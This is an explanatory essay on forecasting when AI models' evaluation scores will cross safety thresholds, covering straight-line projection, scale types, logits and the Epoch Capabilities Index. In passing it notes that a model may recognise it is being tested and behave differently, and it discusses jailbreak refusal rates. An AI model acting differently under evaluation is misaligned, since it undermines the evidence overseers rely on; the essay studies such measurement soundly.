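# Projecting AI evaluation results toward a safety threshold: straight lines, scales and uncertainty

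## Scores, thresholds and the straight-line projection between them

AI developers test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for safe behaviour, such as refusing to help someone who wants to break in. Several developers have set thresholds for these results and committed in writing to add safeguards once a model becomes too capable, or to hold back a release until a model behaves safely enough. To estimate when later models will reach a threshold, developers usually draw a straight line through the results of past models and extend it until it meets the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimated date depends heavily on what the numbers mean.

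### Evaluations and scores

An evaluation tests an AI system under stated conditions. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues at the AI security company Pattern Labs add that evaluators usually have a purpose in mind, and that for a safety evaluation the purpose is to inform a decision, such as whether to release a model or restrict who may use it. In their example from computer security, evaluators give the model program code with a flaw that can be exploited to reach a hidden piece of text. The model passes if it submits that text.

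A score is the number a model receives in an evaluation, such as how many of a hundred tasks it solves. Evaluators of safe behaviour measure other things, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Sometimes they count failures, so a lower score is better.

The same task can measure different abilities depending on how the evaluators set it up. Gekker and colleagues point out that if the flaw used in the task appeared in the model's training data, the model may write out the solution from memory, and the test then measures skill at exploiting flaws but not at finding new ones. If the evaluators keep the flaw out of the training data but leave the internet on, the model can look it up. Switching the internet off prevents this, but the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online.

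According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that test material might have leaked into the training data and Astra might have memorized it. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, which showed that its ability was real. Testing on newer flaws does not make the 100% score more useful for forecasting, however, because a better successor cannot score higher on ExploitBench, so its results on that test cannot show any progress.

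### Why developers set thresholds in advance

A threshold is the level at which a rule, policy or developer's commitment requires a change. Google DeepMind bases its policy on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for cyber attacks when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. For a model at this level, the company recommends stronger protection against theft and requires a safety case before general release. A safety case is a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

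OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. With a Critical model that duty begins during development, whether or not the company plans a release. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so these terms may change.)

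One reason to fix such levels early is that people agree more easily before they see a result. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold while they design the evaluation, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over a finished result. Once there is a result, the developer has usually paid for the model and has a commercial reason to find the threshold too strict.

The other part is preparation time, because developers have to work on safeguards against severe harm before they have clear evidence that a model could cause it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an evidence dilemma. It proposes matching each capability threshold to a measurable score on an evaluation, forecasting when models will reach it, and timing the safeguards accordingly.

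Astra shows how short the notice can be without a good forecast. OpenAI planned well ahead, publishing its framework in December 2023, when models were nowhere near the thresholds. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations of the preceding few days, and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical.

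Developers also have outside reasons to set thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces these to the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which the leading AI companies promised to state what level of severe risk they would regard as intolerable, and to newer laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in most of the company policies it surveyed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers compare evaluation results with these thresholds to see whether a model has crossed them.

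That comparison is hard because the results are numbers and the thresholds are mostly sentences. Nobody can look up which percentage on which test corresponds to "severe scale". As Anterola and colleagues observe, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also depends on harm in the world, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Companies often rely on private tests as well, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gekker and colleagues allow a threshold to take several forms, including a test score, a number of flaws found from a given list, and a description such as "high-school level". A straight-line projection can use a score or a count, but it can use a description only after somebody turns it into a number.

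### Two directions of projection

A projection is an estimate of future scores that continues the pattern of past ones, and the crossing date is when the projected score reaches the threshold. Developers need these dates for two opposite purposes.

As a model's capability score rises toward a critical level, its developer needs to know how much time is left to prepare. Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running its evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. It now also sets alert thresholds slightly below those levels. It may move the alert thresholds if progress starts to outpace the safety buffer, which is the distance between an alert threshold and the critical level above it.

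When a safety score is rising toward a required standard, the developer has to estimate how long to delay release. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened such protections. It also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August 2026, that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models do what their developers intend. The run resumed ten days later. Google evidently has required standards too, since it wrote in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". Zvi quotes this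 in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model's safety reports.

Assuming fast progress when in doubt is sensible for capability scores, which approach a danger line, but not for safety scores, which approach a safety standard. If the projected date for reaching a danger line is too early, the developer finishes its safeguards before it needs them and wastes some money and perhaps some goodwill. If the date is too late, a model with dangerous abilities arrives while the safeguards are still unfinished. For a safety standard, a date that is too late does little damage, because the release merely waits longer than it had to. If the date is too early, the developer has promised customers a model that will not be safe enough on the day, and it must break the promise or lower the standard.

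The two cases also differ in how much waiting for the actual result protects a developer. If a developer releases a model only after it passes the safety test, an overly optimistic projection causes little more than a delay. Waiting gives no such protection when the threshold marks danger, because by the time the result arrives, the dangerous model already exists.

### The formula and a worked example

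The straight-line method comes down to one formula:

crossing date = today + (threshold − current score) / rate of change

The difference in brackets is the remaining distance to the threshold. Dividing it by the distance covered per month gives the number of months left. Strictly speaking, "today" should be the date of the latest score.

A hypothetical developer tests a model in January, and it solves 30% of the tasks in a cyber evaluation. In July the next model solves 42%, a rise of 12 percentage points in six months, or 2 points a month. The developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it solves 60%, which is 18 points above the July score. At 2 points a month, scores would reach that threshold in nine months, in April of the following year. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to start work on them by October.

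Suppose the developer starts building the safeguards in October, but scores have been rising by 3 points a month since July. The scores will then cross the threshold 18 / 3 = 6 months after July, in January, when the safeguards are half built.

The same formula works for a safety score. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in July, the required level is 95%, and the refusal rate rises by 2.5 percentage points a month. The release then has to wait 15 / 2.5 = 6 months, until January. Here the risk is that progress is slower than projected. At 1.5 points a month the wait is ten months, and a model released in January would refuse only 89%. Counting failures instead of refusals also gives six months, because failures fall from 20% toward 5% at 2.5 points a month, which makes both the distance and the rate negative.

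With more than two past models, a forecaster would normally fit a line through all of the scores and use its slope as the rate. If the scores are not changing, the rate is zero and the formula gives no date. The formula also has no check against impossible results. Refusals on OpenAI's jailbreak tests rose by 32.5 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and another rise of that size would put the next model's refusal rate at 124%.

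### Four assumptions inside the formula

The formula subtracts one number from another and divides by a third, and the result is a meaningful date only if four things hold.

1. The score measures the right thing. This can fail because a model may answer from memory, or may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently there than it would in use.

2. Equal steps in score are equal steps in that thing. This can fail because the tasks a model has yet to solve are often harder than the ones it has solved, so that the 18 points from 42% to 60% may take far more new ability than the 18 points before them; how much this matters depends on the type of scale.

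3. The rate persists. This can fail because AI systems may come to speed up AI research itself, which is why Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually, but assume no limit on progress per calendar year (and why Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for the speed of AI progress).

4. The threshold is a number on the same scale as the score. This can fail because developers write most thresholds in words, and the translation into numbers is itself uncertain: when Anterola and colleagues tried to express cyber thresholds as expected harm per year, they had to supply many of the values from their own judgement, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to give a number at all.

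## What kind of number a score is, and how it moves the projected date

A forecaster who uses the straight-line formula treats equal differences in score as equal amounts of progress. Whether that is right depends on the kind of scale the scores form.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the standard classification of scales in 1946, sorting them by how their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies Stevens's classification to AI.

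Numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Applying any strictly increasing function to them preserves their meaning, because higher values stay higher. Perrier's example is a leaderboard, which shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences between values also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The only change that preserves both the order and the equal differences is to multiply every value by a positive number and add a constant (ax + b), as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of the scale is a convention.

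A ratio scale has a true zero, so only multiplication by a positive number (ax) leaves it intact. Training time and energy use are ratio scales, and it makes sense to say that one training run took twice as long as another. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as labels.)

A score's scale type depends on what people use the score to measure. A test score that counts solved tasks is on a ratio scale, because 40 tasks are exactly twice as many as 20. If people use the same score to measure skill at breaking into computers, it may be only ordinal, because nobody has shown that a model that solves 40 tasks is twice as skilled as one that solves 20, or that going from 40 to 60 takes as much extra skill as going from 20 to 40.

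### Why the crossing stays put while its date moves

An ordinal scale is enough to tell whether the latest model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer applies a strictly increasing function f to every score s and to the threshold T. Then f(s) is at least f(T) exactly when s is at least T. For example, a model with 96% is above a 95% threshold whether the developer writes the scores as percentages, odds or anything else that rises with them.

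The projected date is less robust. On the new scale, the time left is

(f(threshold) − f(current score)) / (change in f per year)

If f has the form ax + b, b drops out of both differences and a cancels in the division, so the date stays the same. The formula therefore needs an interval scale but not a true zero. With any other increasing function, the terms do not cancel. A trend that is straight on one scale is then curved on the other, and a straight line through the same results reaches the same threshold on a different date.

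### One pair of results, three dates

A model family passes 50% of a test one year and 70% the next. The threshold is 95%.

In percentage points, the family gains 20 points a year and has 25 to go. It arrives in 25 / 20 = 1.25 years.

A common alternative is the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of success when the pass rate is p. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. A pass rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. At 70% the odds are 7 to 3 and the logit is 0.847, and at 95% they are 19 to 1 and it is 2.944. The family gains 0.847 a year, so the remaining 2.097 from 70% to 95% takes about 2.5 years.

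The forecaster can also track the logarithm of the failure rate, ln(1−p). It falls by 0.511 in the first year, from −0.693 to −1.204, and has to reach −2.996. At that rate, the remaining 1.792 takes about 3.5 years.

| Scale with steady progress | Change per year | Years to 95% | Years to 99% | Score after one more year | Score after two more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 points more | 1.25 | 1.5 | 90% | 110% (impossible) |
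| Logit | odds times 2.33 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| Logarithm of failure rate | failures times 0.6 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 82% | 89.2% |

Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% delays the projected date by less than three months if the line is fitted to percentage points, but by more than three years if it is fitted to the logarithm of the failure rate. The extra distance is only 4 points on the first scale, whereas on the second it depends on the proportion of failures removed, and going from 95% to 99% means eliminating four fifths of those that remain.

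The two results are not enough to tell which date to believe, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly on every scale. A third result would help only a little. In the table, the logit and failure-rate lines are only 2.5 points apart a year from now, and chance alone can easily move a score that far on a test of 100 tasks. So the forecaster has to choose a scale on other grounds, and each choice is a claim about how progress happens.

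Someone who extends a straight line in percentage points expects the developer's models to solve the same number of additional tasks each year. That is plausible if the tasks range evenly from easy to hard, so that steady growth in ability leads to a steady increase in solved tasks. The increase can't stay steady near the top of the scale, because the test runs out of tasks.

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logit of the score expects the odds of success to grow by the same factor each year. This would happen if all tasks were about equally hard, ability rose steadily, and the odds of solving a task depended exponentially on how far ability exceeds difficulty. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes similar assumptions but lets task difficulty vary.) The logit also treats the two ends of the scale alike, so going from 1% to 2% takes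 as much progress as going from 98% to 99%.

A straight line in the logarithm of the failure rate means that developers remove the same share of the remaining failures every year, here 40%. This suits a system whose failures have many separate causes, if each round of work fixes a constant proportion of them. Near a score of 100%, this scale is almost the same as the logit, because the odds of success are nearly one divided by the failure rate. The two scales give different dates mainly because the rate of progress is estimated from scores between 50% and 70%, where they still give different measurements of the family's progress.

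The choice of scale matters much less when the threshold is close to scores the models have already reached. At a threshold of 80%, the three scales give 6, 8 and 10 months. In the earlier example of a cyber test with a threshold of 60%, the logit line reaches the threshold after a little over eight months instead of nine.

At the bottom of the scale the disagreement is much larger, and the order of the dates changes. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of dangerous tasks one year and its successor solves 2% the next, and the threshold is 50%. In percentage points the crossing is 48 years away. In logits it is five and a half years away, because the odds have doubled. (In the logarithm of the failure rate it is 66 years away, which makes that scale a poor choice for low scores.)

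If progress is steady in logits, a straight-line projection in percentage points puts the crossing too late when a dangerous ability is still rare, and too early when a safety score is already high. Both errors make a model look safer than it is. Even if progress isn't steady in logits, projecting in them avoids impossible results. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, another equal rise in percentage points would put the refusal rate at 124%, while another equal rise in logits would put it at 98.8%. Another equal proportional fall in failures would put it at 98.2%.

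Unlike a single score, an average can cross a threshold on one scale but not on another. Suppose the threshold is an average of 75% over two tests, and a model scores 50% on one and 99% on the other. Its average is 74.5%, just below the threshold. If the developer converts both scores to logits before averaging, the result corresponds to 91%, well above the threshold. A policy that sets a threshold on an average should therefore state which scale to use for averaging.

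### Scores without natural units

Choosing a better transformation helps only if there is some scale on which the scores measure ability evenly. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) have one. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), she argues that the usual benchmark is a mixed set of tasks with a rule for adding up the results, and that its designers choose the tasks without a principle that would make equal steps in score mean equal steps in ability. If many tasks are about equally difficult, scores rise sharply as models pass that level. Where there are few tasks, models can improve a great deal while the score barely moves. A bend in the curve may therefore come from the choice of tasks rather than the pace of AI progress.

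Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems. A new training method may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may all have needed a single skill that the model had lacked. Telling these apart requires looking at which problems the model solved, which uses the benchmark more as a collection of test cases than as a measuring instrument.

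Even the ranking of two models can be doubtful. Vaintrob describes one model that solves about 40% of the ordinary FrontierMath problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, and another that solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the extra-hard ones. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models had roughly these scores in December 2025. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hard problems get.

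She puts more trust in some scales, including those that measure quantities that exist outside the test, such as how much faster people work with a model's help, how much money an AI agent earns, or METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete. She also accepts ratings whose units come from the activity itself, as in chess, where a rating difference corresponds to a chance of winning. For ordinary benchmarks, she would use the scores only to rank models loosely and to check whether a model can do a particular thing yet, and would not extend trend lines.

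Vaintrob presents her essay only as an argument. She has no background in benchmarking or statistics, and she writes that she does not know how distorted existing benchmarks are. As informal evidence, she says that benchmarks of this kind do not seem to jump or flatten at the same times, and that their jumps do not always match her impression of which models were big improvements. Different choices of tasks would produce that pattern, but so would models that improve at different skills at different times. Still, in the worked example, two scales that agree on every ranking give dates more than two years apart for the same crossing, which supports her main point.

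Her objection does not rule out projections based on the time lag between models, which she mentions herself. Suppose the leading developer's model reached 70% on a test in March and a freely downloadable model reached 70% in December. The lag is nine months on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, because both models reached the same score. If the leading model has just crossed a danger threshold, a forecaster can add nine months to estimate when anyone will be able to download a model that does the same. That estimate still assumes that the lag stays constant, but it does not require the scale to have equal steps. This method can't forecast the leading developer's progress, because no other developer is ahead.

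### Can a line stay straight on a distorted scale?

A commenter on Vaintrob's essay questioned her advice against extending trend lines. The commenter assumed they agreed that straight lines tend to stay straight on scales with natural units. They disagreed about scales distorted in a simple way to make past results fall on a straight line. If such lines usually fail to continue, there should be examples, and the commenter asked her for one.

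This is a reasonable reply when the threshold is itself a score. A developer that must act when a model reaches 60% on a certain test wants to know when that will happen. If scores have followed a regular path for years, the developer can extend the path without knowing how much ability each point stands for.

But a straight line through past scores is weak evidence for a projection if the forecaster was free to choose the scale. Any steadily rising series is perfectly straight on some scale. For example, if each score is replaced by the date on which models reached it, the line is straight by construction. That scale gives no information about the future, because no model has reached the higher scores and nothing fixes their values. The reply therefore depends mostly on the scale being simple. The logit and the logarithm of the failure rate are single formulas that fix the spacing of all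 scores in advance, including those that no model has reached. A curve with several adjustable parameters can fit almost any past results and still produce almost any projection.

A fair test would use benchmarks whose later results are already known. Researchers would hide the later half of each series, choose the simple scale that makes the earlier half straightest, fix that choice, extend the line and compare it with the hidden results. They would then repeat this with measures that have natural units. If the lines on distorted scales miss by no more than the others, the commenter is right. The test would have to include benchmarks on which progress stalled, not only the ones people still plot, since a benchmark often stays popular because models keep improving on it. It should also cover scores near the ends of the scale, because the simple scales hardly differ in the middle.

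### From score to skill, and from skill to harm

Even if the reply is right about scores, most thresholds are meant to prevent a harm, and linking a test score to that harm takes two separate steps. The first goes from the score to the skill the test is supposed to measure, and the second goes from that skill to the harm.

Perrier similarly distinguishes a raw benchmark score, which is the instrument's reading, from the skill behind it, which researchers have to infer with a statistical model. Vaintrob argues that the relation between score and skill can be curved even when an AI model has not memorized the answers.

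The relationship between skill and harm can also be curved. An attacker who can retry without limit does not need a reliable tool. If a model's attacks succeed 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, so most of the danger is present while the score is still close to zero. For a safeguard, most of the risk remains until the score is close to 100%. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts to get past it, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred will succeed, so improving the filter from 99% to 100% reduces the risk more than improving it from 49% to 99%.

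A ranking of models by danger can be right even if the steps from score to skill and from skill to danger are inexact. If a higher score usually means more skill, and more skill usually means more danger, then the model with the higher score is probably more dangerous. Projecting a date is harder because it depends on the size of the differences. Both relations would have to be close to straight lines, or someone would have to know their shape and correct for it.

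Exam results are good enough to sort people into jobs, as another of Vaintrob's commenters argued in defence of percentages. But schools and employers mostly use them through pass marks and rankings, which need only the order of the scores. Few people would extrapolate from a pupil's marks at ages ten and eleven to predict when she will be ready to work as an engineer.

The same two steps also stand between harm and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

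### Attempts to build a better scale

Measurement theorists ask what must be true of AI systems for an interval scale of their ability to exist. Perrier starts from the representational theory of measurement, in which a scale assigns numbers to things so that relations between the numbers match observed relations between the things. Ordering models by capability requires comparisons to be transitive, so if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. The comparisons must also be complete, meaning that any two models can be compared. When one model is better at easy mathematics and another at hard mathematics, there may be no single order, and Perrier suggests using several dimensions or a partial order instead.

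An interval scale requires more, but not necessarily a natural unit. Perrier points to additive conjoint measurement, which applies when two factors jointly produce a result. It uses only observations of which combinations of the factors give higher results. If these orderings meet certain conditions, researchers can assign numbers to both factors so that their sums reproduce every ordering, and those numbers form interval scales. Perrier sketches a research programme but does not test whether AI results meet these conditions.

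A group around José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València has built scales for AI evaluation, and one of Vaintrob's commenters offered this work as an answer to her. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand that a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to "5 and above". The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks on every rubric. To measure a model's ability on one demand, the researchers select the tasks on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

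This removes one of Vaintrob's complaints, since the ability doesn't depend on the mix of tasks in the test. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the selected tasks. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the level-5 tasks were repeated 500 times in the test, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Ratings on the 18 demands also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the other methods they tried, which suggests that the levels capture something real about difficulty.

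The levels may not be equally far apart. Zhou and colleagues intend them to form ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, and they interpret doubling the level as halving the logarithm of the odds of success. But on the logistic curves they fit, that logarithm falls by the same amount with each level, so doubling the level does not in general halve it. This matters little for projection, which needs only equal intervals. The intervals are also uncertain, however, because raters assign only whole numbers and Zhou and colleagues concede that the rubrics show an order from 0 to 5. They chose the spacing by the rule of thumb that roughly one person in ten should succeed at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on.

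Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this rule against human results. They collected questions with known success rates from reasoning tests and school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, and had language models estimate what share of the world population would answer each question correctly. If the rule were right, each level up would cut that share to a tenth. For "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task, each level cut it to about one thirty-second. For knowledge, each level cut it to about a fifth, and for comprehension the share hardly changed. A model that gains one level a year in both volume and comprehension is therefore making more progress in volume, at least as measured by how many people could match it.

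These factors are rough. When Romero and colleagues had language models estimate a full group's results from a subgroup's, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on one reasoning test and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. There are no true figures for the world population to compare estimates with. Romero and colleagues also fit a single factor to each group of abilities, so the steps within one ability could still be uneven.

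Recalibrating the levels still involves a choice of scale. Measuring difficulty by the logarithm of the share of people who succeed again treats equal proportional changes as equal steps. The logit of that share would give nearly the same spacing for very hard tasks, but not for tasks that most people can do. AI ability also may not grow evenly on a scale based on how few people succeed, since a task that almost everyone fails can be easy for a machine. These levels give a forecaster a more stable number than a percentage, but the forecaster still has to check whether progress on it has been steady across past models.

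## Scales estimated from many benchmarks at once

The rubric levels require someone to rate what each task demands. A scale can also be estimated from test results alone, and new tests can then be added as models outgrow the old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on one common scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

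### How item response theory links tests

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. Raw marks don't allow this, because 60% on a hard exam may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. In the simplest version of the theory, every student has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the odds of a right answer depend only on the difference:

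odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty)

Chess ratings work in nearly the same way, with an opponent in place of the question.

Comparing two exams requires some overlap, such as a group of students who sat both. If those students do worse on the second exam, it is harder, and the size of the drop shows by how much. Likewise, when AI models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers add a harder one and run it on some models that also have useful scores on the old one.

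Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the method behind ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treated each benchmark as a single question with partial credit, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Such gaps are tolerable as long as other models have scores that link the benchmarks. A drawback of using whole benchmarks is that if someone published one benchmark's questions as two separate benchmarks, those questions would count double.

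### The ECI equation

The index comes from one equation for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the equation gives a score of 50%. A model whose capability is above the benchmark's difficulty should score more than 50%, and one whose capability is below it should score less.

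The slope α_b sets how fast the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that such differences come from how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. When the questions are similarly difficult, the test is sensitive over a narrow range of capability, and more variation widens that range but makes the test less sensitive within it.

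The last symbol, σ, is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% along an S-shaped curve.

Each model has only one C_m, so the equation assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The simplification matters a good deal for thresholds on one dangerous skill because, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

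### From scores to distances

Solving the equation for capability gives

C_m = D_b + ln(p/(1−p)) / α_b

where p is the model's score. The fraction is the logit of the score divided by the slope. Here are three scores on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and on the two benchmarks from Epoch's comparison:

| Score | Distance from the benchmark's difficulty (slope 1) | Implied ECI on WeirdML | Implied ECI on ARC-AGI |
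|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 unit below | 133 | 141 |
| 50% | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| 88% | 2 units above | 170 | 155 |

On this scale, the step from 50% to 88% is twice as long as the step from 27% to 50%, although it is only 1.65 times as long in percentage points. With a single benchmark, the scale is the logit scale in different units, so a straight-line projection gives the same crossing date on both.

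The gain comes from chaining benchmarks together. Suppose model X scores 50% on an old test. Model Y scores 88% on the old test and 27% on a new one. Model Z scores 50% on the new test, and nobody has bothered to run it on the old one. If both slopes are 1, Y is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. Z is therefore 3 units more capable than X, even though X and Z have no test in common. (In practice the slopes are unknown too, and several models have to take both tests. If two models are 1 logit apart on the old test and 2 logits apart on the new one, the new slope is twice the old.)

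Links of this kind need scores from the middle of the range. Going from 98% to 99% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, so a handful of faulty questions can shift a model's estimated capability a long way. Under Epoch's formula for the noise in scores, a score of 99% measures capability about five times less precisely than one of 50%. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

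### The joint fit, and why zero and unit are conventions

The difficulties and slopes aren't known beforehand, so a computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. Neither fit uses release dates or computing power, so if ECI rises in a straight line over time, that trend isn't built into the method.

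Because the scores are estimated jointly from all the benchmarks, adding a benchmark can change the scores of old models. Epoch AI says that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. A policy that set its threshold at, say, an ECI of 170 would need to state which edition of the index applies, or how to convert the threshold for later editions.

Researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit themselves, because the benchmark scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same, because the differences between them don't change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores the same, because each difference multiplied by its slope doesn't change. Ho and colleagues gave the language benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5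 at its high setting at 2.65. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the projected date of crossing a threshold.

### Is ECI an interval scale?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a 10-point jump from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

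ECI is an interval scale if every benchmark follows a logistic curve and the curves differ only in position and steepness. In that case, the only changes to the scale that keep the curves logistic are moving its zero point and changing its unit.

Without that assumption, the scores fix only the order of the models. Suppose someone replaces ECI with a scale that doubles for every 5 ECI points, and redraws each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score is the same as before, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. The redrawn curves are no longer logistic, but that counts against them only if there was a reason to expect logistic curves in the first place. (Psychometricians have methods that do without an assumed curve, known as Mokken scaling, and these do give only an order.)

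The choice of scale can change a projected date by many years. If a developer's best model goes from 150 to 160 on ECI in a year and the threshold is 180, the remaining 20 points take two more years at the same rate. On a scale that doubles every 5 ECI points, with 150 set to 1, the developer has gone from 1 to 4 and the threshold is 64. At 3 units a year, the remaining 60 take twenty years. Such a scale is plausible, since Epoch found when it launched the index that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

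Plotting models' logits on one benchmark against their logits on another partly tests the logistic assumption. If the assumption is right, the points should fall on a straight line, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues made a related comparison by replacing the logistic curve with a clipped line, on which scores rise evenly with capability between limits of 0 and 100%. The clipped line fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the logistic curve. It also predicted scores left out of the fit similarly well, so present data evidently aren't enough to distinguish the two.

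On a single benchmark, the two curves can give very different dates, because the clipped line in effect measures progress in percentage points and the logistic curve measures it in logits. The choice of curve should matter less for an index built from many benchmarks, because most levels of capability have some benchmark on which models score in the middle, where the two curves nearly agree. The exception is the top of the scale, where a projection toward a danger threshold starts. Few models score well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most results fall on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

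ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of ECI. This suggests that the general upward trend hardly depends on the exact spacing of the scores, but it is little evidence that ECI's intervals are equal. Any set of values without big gaps or clusters correlates strongly with its own ranks, and for a large sample from a bell curve the correlation is about 0.98. Ranks are also a bad scale for projection, because if a company released ten small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would climb ten places instead of one for the same progress.

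A separate problem is that one ECI point raises the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, a point would change the odds equally on each of them, just as a given difference in chess ratings means the same change in odds against every opponent.

### Benchmarks built around the models they test

Another objection is that a trend in ECI may partly reflect changes in the benchmarks. Designers have little use for a test that every current model passes or that no model will pass for years, so they write tests that separate today's models and the next few. The tests they write therefore depend on the models being measured.

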